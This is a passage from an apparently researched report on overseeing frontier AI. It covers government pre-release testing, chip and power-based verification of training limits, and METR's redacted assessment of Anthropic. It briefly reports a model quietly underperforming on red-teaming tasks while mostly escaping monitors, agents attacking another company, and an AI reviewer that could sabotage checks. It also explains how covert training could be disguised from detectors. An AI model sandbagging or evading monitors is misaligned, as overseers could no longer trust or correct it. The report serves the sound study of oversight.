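Governments can also lose access. AISI has usually tested new models before their public release. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. A senior American official described the request as standing policy and said of the developers, "they're American companies". Under this policy, one government's testers can no longer count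 on checking another's work before a model goes on sale. The American tests of hacking ability are also voluntary, under a framework that the White House finished in August, as *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports.

There is little public evidence that a government test has changed a release. An institute may tell a company about a flaw privately, and the company may fix it before launch, so outsiders would see only an ordinary release. This is a reasonable way for testing to work, but it makes the benefit almost impossible for outsiders to measure.

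### What companies found without outsiders

The clearest changes to recent releases came from the companies' own decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Two months later, Anthropic postponed a model by six weeks and limited how employees could use it. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei said the tools for detecting misuse were not yet good enough for such a capable model, and that the delay could grow if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Outside evaluators already had access to Anthropic by then and may have influenced the decision, but Amodei presented it as the company's own.

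Developers also catch some failures by using their models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used what it learned to write better tests. OpenAI published this account on July 20, the same day it found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

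OpenAI also found that its GPT-6 Astra model had been quietly underperforming on safety research tasks such as red-teaming. Kovacs (2026) reported in November that the company's monitors had mostly missed the behaviour (*OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*).

These cases weaken the claim that only outsiders will find problems. Employees see far more of a model than an outside evaluator can in six days or three weeks, and some of them actively look for failures. But the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to publish them. An outside evaluator with a right to publish provides some protection if a company finds a similar problem and doesn't disclose it.

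### Why finding flaws is not yet evidence of less harm

The evidence that outside monitors can detect problems is fairly good. They found new gaps in both of the monitoring systems they tested and corrected a common misunderstanding of the year's most serious incident. But these companies all volunteered. A company that expects an embarrassing result is less likely to invite outside monitors, so these findings may understate the problems at other companies.

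The evidence that monitoring reduces harm is weak, and a few more years of similar evidence would not strengthen it much. Nobody has compared companies that host evaluators with similar companies that do not. Serious incidents are also too rare for a simple count to show whether monitoring works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four companies would together average four serious incidents a year without monitoring and two with it. If incidents happen independently at a steady rate, the companies would still have two or fewer in about 24% of years without monitoring. Over three years, the expected totals would be twelve and six, and the chance of six or fewer without monitoring would fall to about 5%. By then, the models would have changed too much for the comparison to be very useful.

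Counting smaller events would give researchers more data, because agents attack other companies much less often than they leave their test environments or use passwords they should not have. But a company learns of these smaller events largely through monitoring, so one that monitors its agents well will tend to report more of them than one that monitors little. If outside evaluators persuade a company to extend its monitoring, its number of known incidents may rise even while the real number falls.

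## Could a secret or forbidden training run be caught?

The outside evaluators of 2026 had only the access that companies gave them. A company or government that meant to break a rule on AI development would keep them out or show them something false. To catch it, inspectors need traces that are hard to hide or fake, and most proposals involve looking for those traces in compute.

### Why inspectors would watch chips

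Data and algorithms are easy to carry across a border, but frontier training also takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how concentrated the industry is: ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Governments could watch these few factories, count every new chip and record who received it.

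Large numbers of chips also use a lot of power. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that about 20,000 H100s running constantly for two years could perform 10^27 operations. With cooling, they would use about 32 megawatts, the same as 26,000 American homes. Satellites can readily spot a site of that size.

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would have to track new chips, check what known chips are doing and find any hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because better algorithms will let cheats use smaller data centres.

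### Shavit's scheme for known chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model, describes how inspectors could check known chips without trusting their owner. Repeating a training run with the same data and settings produces nearly the same weights at every point, so a sample of the weights can serve as a fingerprint of the whole run.

1. Governments register each chip at the factory and keep a directory of owners.
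2. At random moments, built-in software on the chip copies whatever part of the model's weights is in its memory. It also stores a hash of the copy, which is a short code that practically no other data would produce.
3. The developer keeps a record of each training run, with the data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and collect the stored hashes.
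5. For every hash, the developer has to produce the matching weights and the record of the run they came from.
6. Inspectors re-run a few stretches of that training. They start from one saved copy of the weights, feed in the recorded data and see whether they arrive close to the next saved copy.
7. If the record holds up, they use it to work out how much compute the run took and what data went into it, and compare both with the rules.

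The re-run can only come close to the saved copy, because small hardware errors make even an honest repetition differ slightly. The test therefore has to accept near matches, which gives a forger some room. Researchers have produced false records that passed an earlier version of the test, and Shavit left a forgery-proof version as an open problem. He suggests making developers commit to their data and settings before training begins, so that they could not tailor a false record to the weights the chip happened to save. This is harder with reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily, because the model generates much of its training data as it goes.

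Chips also do work other than training, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell the two apart. He thought owners would have to exempt some of their chips from the scheme until someone found a way. Many chips sold before 2023 also lack the security features the scheme needs.

### How many chips inspectors need to sample

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip, because a single chip with the wrong weights in its log is enough to expose a run. Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips and secretly uses 200 of them for a month. If each chip saves a sample every ten days on average, as in Shavit's example, a chip that took part has a 95% chance of holding at least one. A chip picked at random then has a 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 chance of giving the run away, and the chance that inspecting s chips will catch it is

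1 − (1 − 0.019)^s.

| Chips inspected | Share of the company's chips | Chance of catching the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 62% |
| 100 | 1% | 85% |
| 200 | 2% | 98% |

Inspectors would need about 1,000 inspections to reach the same 85% for a run on only 20 chips, or for a 200-chip run at a company with 100,000 chips. The number of inspections needed therefore grows with the total stock of chips and shrinks with the size of the run inspectors want to catch.

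Shavit estimated how many chips inspectors worldwide would have to sample to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. He assumed there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimated that inspectors would have to sample about 232,000 a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had in 2021.

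The world has since acquired more than 20 million frontier AI chips, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. That would roughly double the number of inspectors needed. Enforcing the 10^24 limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would then multiply that number by ten, to over 4,600. An inspectorate of that size is expensive but conceivable. The calculation also assumes that every chip is in the directory and that the forgery problem can be solved.

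### Six layers of verification

A cheat who evades one method may still be caught by another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI development (thousands of chips working for months). In principle, each could be enough on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | What existed in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
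| Security features in chips | Chips log their own work and sign the log | Nvidia, Google, Huawei and others had built or announced early versions, which skilled attackers could probably defeat |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | Designs, with the analysis still unsolved |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate how much computing took place, re-run parts of the declared work and see whether the totals match | Designs, with the analysis still unsolved |
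| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Precedents in other fields, and little to invent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Precedents in other fields, and little to invent |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | In use |

The layers that governments could use soon all depend on people. If each of the six layers independently had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, all six together would expose it 98% of the time, and the three that depend on people would expose it 88% of the time. But an engineer who is too frightened to contact a whistleblower line will probably also lie in an interview, so the real figure for those three could be much closer to 50%. The technical layers are valuable partly because they don't depend on staff being willing to speak up.

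Baker and colleagues also point out that a cheat will target the weakest part of the system. Perfect checks on declared data centres achieve little if nobody looks for undeclared ones.

### Checking where a chip is

One way to locate a chip is to send it a signal from a server and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

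The chip identifies itself with a secret key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracts the key can make a different chip answer in its place. The owner could then leave a decoy behind and ship the real chip abroad.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program has a chip's processing units all try to update a shared counter at once, and the order in which they finish varies from chip to chip. They ran two versions of this test, ten times each, on 24 rented Nvidia H200s. Comparing one new reading with the stored ones identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two readings produced no errors.

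This is a promising result from very few chips. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the fingerprints survive transport, ageing and temperature changes. Timing may be a bigger obstacle, because each reading took about 2.9 seconds. If a cheat could run the program 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would be enough to hide a move of more than 4,000 kilometres. Tee and Happel recognise that an adversary might speed up the program, and suggest keeping many fingerprinting methods in reserve.

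Inspectors can also visit in person, but a 2026 criminal case suggests how an owner might fool them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators had already shipped the servers and put non-working replicas in their place, with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

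Comparing serial numbers with a list would not have exposed such a fraud. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that the equipment works, examine labels for tampering and verify who is showing them around. They also suggest telling owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, which an owner who had only replicas could not do. Nobody yet uses such requests to enforce export controls.

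### Checking what a chip is doing

An owner could keep every chip in its declared place and claim to be serving customers while training a forbidden model. The data centre's power use might reveal the training, because it rises and falls about once a second as the chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm even when its speed changes. The detector needs only a power meter that takes two readings a second and is outside the owner's control. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with false alarms in 1% of recordings of other work. At that rate, a site would produce about three false alarms a day, so inspectors would need to combine many recordings before acting.

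Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work between pauses defeated the detector, and it did so in up to 73% of recordings. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, the disguised training also needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

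Kimpson and colleagues simulated all the power recordings in this study because they had no measurements from a real data centre with many chips. Their detector recognises a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would also trigger it.

Kimpson and colleagues report that, in tests on real hardware, a probe clamped around a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. Readings from inside the chip did so with 98.2% accuracy, but this fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest workloads when someone disguised them. A test's accuracy when the operator is hiding nothing is therefore a poor guide to how well it would detect disguised training.

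### Finding hidden chips

None of these checks works on a chip that inspectors don't know about. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest, but that around a million chips might remain untraced. That is far more than the 20,000 needed for Parshall's two-year run, although the untraced chips probably belong to many owners, most of whom have nothing to hide.

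Satellites can find most data centres that use more than about ten megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. These limits apply to owners who are not trying to hide their data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined government could conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

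A government might try to hide its data centers underground or underwater. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), rivals would be more likely to notice an underwater site during construction or maintenance than once it was running. Intelligence agencies would therefore have to be watching at those times.

A developer hiding a training run could also spread it over many small sites, each training its own copy of the model and exchanging updates over the internet. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds that this would be a cheap way around low compute limits but very expensive at the scale of the largest models. Rahman recommends chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and financial investigation to catch such runs.

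Parshall asks whether electricity use would reveal such sites. A group of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft treaty would leave unregistered, uses about 26 kilowatts with cooling. That is roughly 20 times as much as an average American household uses, so inspectors could largely ignore homes. This partly answers the fear that monitoring would have to extend into them. A small business running the chips would also stand out if it had its own meter, because the chips would run all night, when most businesses use much less power.

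Hiding the chips behind the electricity meter of a much larger business would work better. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to mask 16 H100s. Inspectors could not tell from grid data which of these sites were hiding chips, but they could use the data to list the sites and choose some at random to inspect. The table shows how many sites a covert run would need if it used groups of 16 chips, and how many visits a year would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one of those sites within two years.

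| Size of the run | Sites needed | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^26 operations | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^27 operations | 1,313 | 267 |

The largest run is the easiest to catch because inspectors have to find only one of its many sites. American workplace-safety officials carry out about 30,000 inspections a year, so even the top row is within the capacity of a large agency. The top-row figure rises to about 40,000 under less favourable assumptions about where small groups of chips could be hidden. These figures also assume that inspectors recognise every hidden group they visit. If inspectors missed half of them, they would need about twice as many visits.

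Utilities have already done something similar. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing electricity at about 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much as 16 H100s. The power company BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with what its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. A careful AI developer would be harder to find, because it could run its chips inside a business that pays for the power, which would leave no gap between the two measurements.

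Parshall's method also requires honest data from the utilities. It could help the United States find a rogue company on its own territory, but it would be much less useful against a government that was hiding its own project and could tell the power company what to report.

### Enforcing a ban on research

Monitoring chips will not reveal a better algorithm that exists only in a researcher's notes, and small experiments are nearly as hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The study found that researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing capacity than eight H100s, or around 10^21 operations. The compute limits in the draft treaty, of which Scher was also the lead author, would not apply to work on that scale.

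Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support a ban on such research but does not settle what the ban should cover. The table shows some of the main ones.

| Method | What it could reveal | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers | Secret projects | Someone involved has to be willing to talk |
| International search warrants | Notes, code and records of experiments | Inspectors need a suspect, and governments have never used a similar power under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
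| AI systems that review code at declared laboratories | Forbidden methods | Researchers could trick the reviewing AI, or it could sabotage the check itself |
| Review of all training on monitored chips | Secret discoveries that someone tries to use at scale | It cannot cover hidden chips |
| Tests of new models | Unexplained jumps in capability | Models can recognise tests, and nobody can reliably predict how capable a model should be |
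| Polygraphs | Lies in interviews | Scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening |

Reviewing large training runs may be the most useful of these methods, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale. A covert team could invent a technique on a few chips but would eventually want to test it on thousands. If every data centre that large were inspected, the team would have to reveal the technique or leave it untested at that scale.

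Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be best at finding covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a good model for rewarding informants. It pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Few people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which also makes covert projects easier to find.

Covert projects may become harder to catch through informants. If AI models do most AI research, these projects will need few human experts, so few people will be able to report them. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in 2026. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem because they could house both the experiments and the AI models running them.

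### What happened in Iraq and the Soviet Union

Nuclear inspections failed seriously in Iraq in the 1980s. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. But it was secretly working on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha, a complex the inspectors visited. The inspectors had neither the authority nor the information to look beyond what Iraq had declared. They learned how large the programme was only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the United Nations gave them broad powers to search the country and intelligence helped them decide where to look.

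In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their existing inspection agreements. It requires them to declare much more of their nuclear activity. It also lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of secret work.

A country could do as Iraq did and open its declared sites to inspectors while training a model in an undeclared data centre, perhaps in the building next door. Shavit's checks could work perfectly on every declared chip and still miss the forbidden run. Inspectors would need the right to visit undeclared sites from the start, because with AI they are unlikely to have six years to correct the mistake of checking only declared ones.

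The Soviet biological weapons programme shows the risk of a ban without inspections. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards expanded its secret work through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

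A ban on AI research would pose much the same problem. Work on a permitted medical model can look like work on a forbidden general one, just as vaccine research can look like weapons research. A small laboratory may be enough for either kind of forbidden work. The Soviet case also weakens the case for relying on whistleblowers. Thousands of people knew that their country was breaking a treaty, but it took more than a decade for one of them to give the West a full account. A programme of rewards and asylum might have produced a defector sooner, but scientists in a closed country would still have needed a way to reach it.

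Inspection has worked better when inspectors could measure whether something was banned. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no equivalent measurement could show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. A limit on compute comes closest to the missile case, because inspectors can count chips and operations. Under a ban on research that "advances towards superintelligence", inspectors would be left arguing about whether the research they found was banned.

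### How much detection is enough to deter

Parshall takes a condition for deterring cheats from the mathematics of arms-control inspections. If a cheat gets nothing when inspectors catch it, cheating is not worthwhile once

chance of being caught > gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

If the penalty is four times the gain, a chance of being caught above 20% is enough to deter cheating. If the two are equal, the chance must be above 50%. Parshall's target of 95% would deter anyone whose gain was less than 19 times the penalty.

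Inspectors are more likely to catch a covert training run if it takes a long time. If they had a 10% chance of discovering it in any given month, they would catch a two-year run 92% of the time, but a run of four and a half months only 38% of the time. Those durations come from Parshall's estimates of the longest run worth starting, which is about four and a half months at present rates of progress and would be about two years under a treaty that slowed progress. Anything longer would be overtaken by a later run with better chips and methods. Restricting research could therefore also help inspectors catch forbidden training, because a cheat with few chips could take longer but would risk discovery the whole time. A cheat in a hurry would need more chips and so would be more likely to be discovered in any given month.

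The condition holds only if inspectors stop the run before it produces a useful model. Shavit warns that once someone has trained a model, they can copy its weights undetectably and run it on ordinary consumer hardware. A cheater who finishes before inspectors arrive may therefore keep the whole gain, and the penalty has to be much heavier to deter them. If the chance of being caught is 50%, the penalty has to exceed twice the gain, rather than just the gain itself.

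Companies and individual researchers should be fairly easy to deter. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut total effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because investors would withdraw and most people would obey the law. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on whether people believe they would be prosecuted. But a government running a covert project can protect its scientists from prosecution. If it also expects superintelligence to permanently end its rivalry with another power, it may value success at more than 19 times any penalty its rivals could impose, in which case even a 95% chance of discovery would not deter it.

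## Can developers be checked without giving away their secrets?

Honest developers also have reasons to keep inspectors out. The facts that best show how dangerous a company's work has become are often the ones its competitors would most like to have. For example, the best evidence of whether AI is speeding up a company's research would include how much more capability the company now gets from the same compute, which training methods produced the gain, and what still slows its researchers down. A rival could use that information to choose its next experiments, and a spy could use it to decide which files to steal.

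Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. It instead shows the information to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic in late 2026 is the fullest test of that approach so far.

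### How fast is Anthropic's research moving?

METR published its assessment on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

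The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

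Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Access to the unreleased models made that argument much harder to believe.

There are still good reasons to doubt the number. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, meaning that a year of work would bring between about 13 months and almost three years of progress at the old rate. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the newest models, and METR does not know how far the scores reflect ability in messier work.

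The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. AI working by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but researchers told METR they saw "signs of life".

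### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence from the published assessment to avoid helping competitors. METR did list the kinds of evidence removed. According to Bot Mutiny, these included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The missing material on bottlenecks is a serious loss. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. That finding may matter more than the figure of 1.9, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check it. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, so other experts might have read it differently.

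Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a competitor that knew which obstacle Anthropic had just overcome would know where to look for its own next gain. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may welcome fast progress, so Anthropic had some incentive to let METR publish the main finding. Even so, Anthropic alone decided what to remove. METR could expose a blatant abuse, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

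A company can also prevent an assessor from reaching a finding at all. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion that the company might have needed to redact.

Secrecy limited METR's spring assessment of four companies much less, since METR said it had flagged any redaction that was important to its conclusions. Much of the evidence concerned safeguards. Knowing a competitor's safeguards does little to help a company build a better model, but learning why the competitor's research is speeding up might help a lot.

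In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing for herself rather than for METR, doubts that confidential judgement is enough. An accountant can keep a client's books private because the profession has agreed on rules for sound books. Cotra argues that AI safety has no such rules yet. Companies seldom make standardised claims that an auditor could verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If so, an evaluator has to use judgement at almost every step, and other scientists can't correct or learn from that judgement if they never see the evidence behind it.

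Some compromises would do Anthropic little harm. A second evaluation organisation could read the same private evidence and say whether it agreed. Anthropic could also lift its redactions after a set time, since a training method is no longer worth hiding once competitors have discovered it. Publishing the redacted material after a year would help scientists improve their methods, though it would come too late to inform decisions about the next model.

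### Two versions of one risk report

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers what Anthropic had told the public in August about automating its own research. The reviewers agree that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, and they think it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. They had a private version of the company's report and could compare it with the public one.

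The public version acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products, but that the company did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research.

The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

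Both the public and private versions can be accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic was further from doubling its speed, and more certain of that, than it was. Trade secrecy is a weak excuse here, because admitting the uncertainty would have told competitors very little more than the published sentence did. The comparison is good evidence that evaluators should see the private version of a company's report, even if they can publish only part of what they learn.

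METR had been able to say less about an earlier report, Anthropic's February risk report. That report relied on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, but gave only summaries of the results. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence.

### Letting evaluators in without letting secrets out

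GovAI notes that evaluators who work on site are more likely to leave with trade secrets, partly because they may come across sensitive information by accident. Companies can reduce this risk in several ways, but most of them also limit what the evaluators can find.

| Precaution | What it protects | What it may cost the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Company laptops and accounts | Files, which evaluators cannot easily copy to their own machines | Privacy, because the company can see which files interest them |
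| Supervised rooms | Training code and other highly sensitive records | Candid conversations, and records they don't know to ask for |
| Separation from unrelated work | Projects outside the assessment | Chance discoveries, and problems that begin in those projects |
| Screened notes | Details that would otherwise leave the building | Exact figures that a colleague could check later |
| Vetting and cooling-off periods | Knowledge that evaluators carry in their heads | Colleagues, since fewer experts will accept the terms |
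| Agreed inspection points | Everything elsewhere on the site | Anything that happens elsewhere on the site |

The AI Futures Project expects most algorithms that leak from a guarded site to leak through people's memories, which screening notes can't prevent. Cooling-off periods help because a former evaluator who has to wait a year before joining a competitor will bring older information, but they can't stop someone from telling a friend.

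A few evaluators add less risk of a leak when many people already know the secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who knows a training method has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year. If 500 employees know it, the chance of at least one leak is 39.4%, and adding six evaluators raises it to 39.7%. If only 30 employees know it, adding six evaluators raises the chance from 3.0% to 3.5%, an increase of about a fifth. A company could therefore reasonably show evaluators most of what its engineers know and still restrict its most closely held methods.

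That calculation leaves out theft from the evaluation organisation, which may hold information from several developers at once. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks in its August security update. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers searched its public-facing systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both attacks as near misses and increased its spending on security. Keeping the evidence on the developer's own computers would avoid much of this danger.

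### What nuclear inspectors agreed not to see

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar conflict in the early 1980s. Several countries were building centrifuge plants to enrich uranium and had to accept inspections without revealing how to build a centrifuge. Routine IAEA inspections already relied on "strategic points", agreed places in a plant where inspectors could measure the nuclear material passing through.

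Measuring at a few points can work because uranium doesn't vanish. If 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium enters a plant, it contains about 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. If 100 kilograms of reactor fuel comes out at 4% uranium-235, that accounts for 4 kilograms, and the remaining 900 kilograms of uranium should contain the other 3.1. Inspectors can weigh and sample all three without looking at a centrifuge. If the totals don't match, the plant's operator has to explain the difference.

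The plant could still have made bomb-grade uranium from undeclared material, so the countries agreed to a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls, with inspectors let in within two hours of asking. Inspectors could see whether anyone had rearranged the pipes, but not how the machines worked inside. The later Additional Protocol has a similar rule called managed access. A host can protect commercially sensitive information during a visit, as long as inspectors can still do what they need to rule out undeclared material.

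Compute is the closest equivalent in AI. Inspectors could measure power or data at the edge of a data centre without examining the training code. This would suit a limit on the size of training runs, but it would not detect better algorithms. Inspectors who only counted operations at Anthropic would have seen nothing unusual while its progress sped up.

### Proving which model gave an answer

Cryptography may let a company prove some facts about a model while keeping the model secret. An evaluator who has tested one version of a model could use such a proof to check whether customers are getting the same version. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and several universities, describes a prototype called FlashProve.

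1. The company computes a short code from the model's weights and some random numbers, and publishes it. The code is called a commitment, because the company cannot later switch to other weights and still match it.
2. The evaluator sends the model a question and receives an answer.
3. The company's software records the arithmetic that led from the question to the answer. It encodes the record as polynomials, in such a way that a false step anywhere would change the values almost everywhere.
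4. A procedure that the company can't control picks a few points at random. The company supplies the values at those points, with evidence that they come from the committed weights.
5. The evaluator's software checks that the values fit together as correct arithmetic would require. The company has mixed random numbers into the record, so the values give away nothing about the weights.

Checking a few random points is enough because two different polynomials seldom agree. If their degree is at most 1,000, they have the same value at no more than 1,000 points. A checker that picks one point at random from two billion has at most a one in two million chance of missing a false claim, and a second independent check reduces this to at most one in four trillion.

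The random numbers in the first step also matter because individual rows of a compressed model's weights can have so few likely values that an outsider could guess one, compute its code and see whether it matched. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) prevents this by adding fresh random numbers to each row.

FlashProve works on a large model, but slowly. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model whose weights anyone can download. Preparing the commitment, which would cover roughly 16 million requests, took about 39 minutes. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in about 20 seconds. Producing proofs took about 72 times as much computing per GPU as running the model normally, and 94 times under the heaviest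 load.

At that price a company could not prove every answer, but proving a random sample might be enough. If an evaluator chose one answer in a thousand after the company had sent them all, the proofs would add about 7% to the cost of running the model. If the company secretly used a cheaper model for a tenth of its answers, checking 100 random answers would almost certainly expose it, because the chance that all 100 would be genuine is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%.

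Some proof systems would reveal the model itself. *Sable* (2026) describes one meant for models whose weights are already public, and warns that a company using it for a closed model would in effect publish the weights.

### What a proof leaves out

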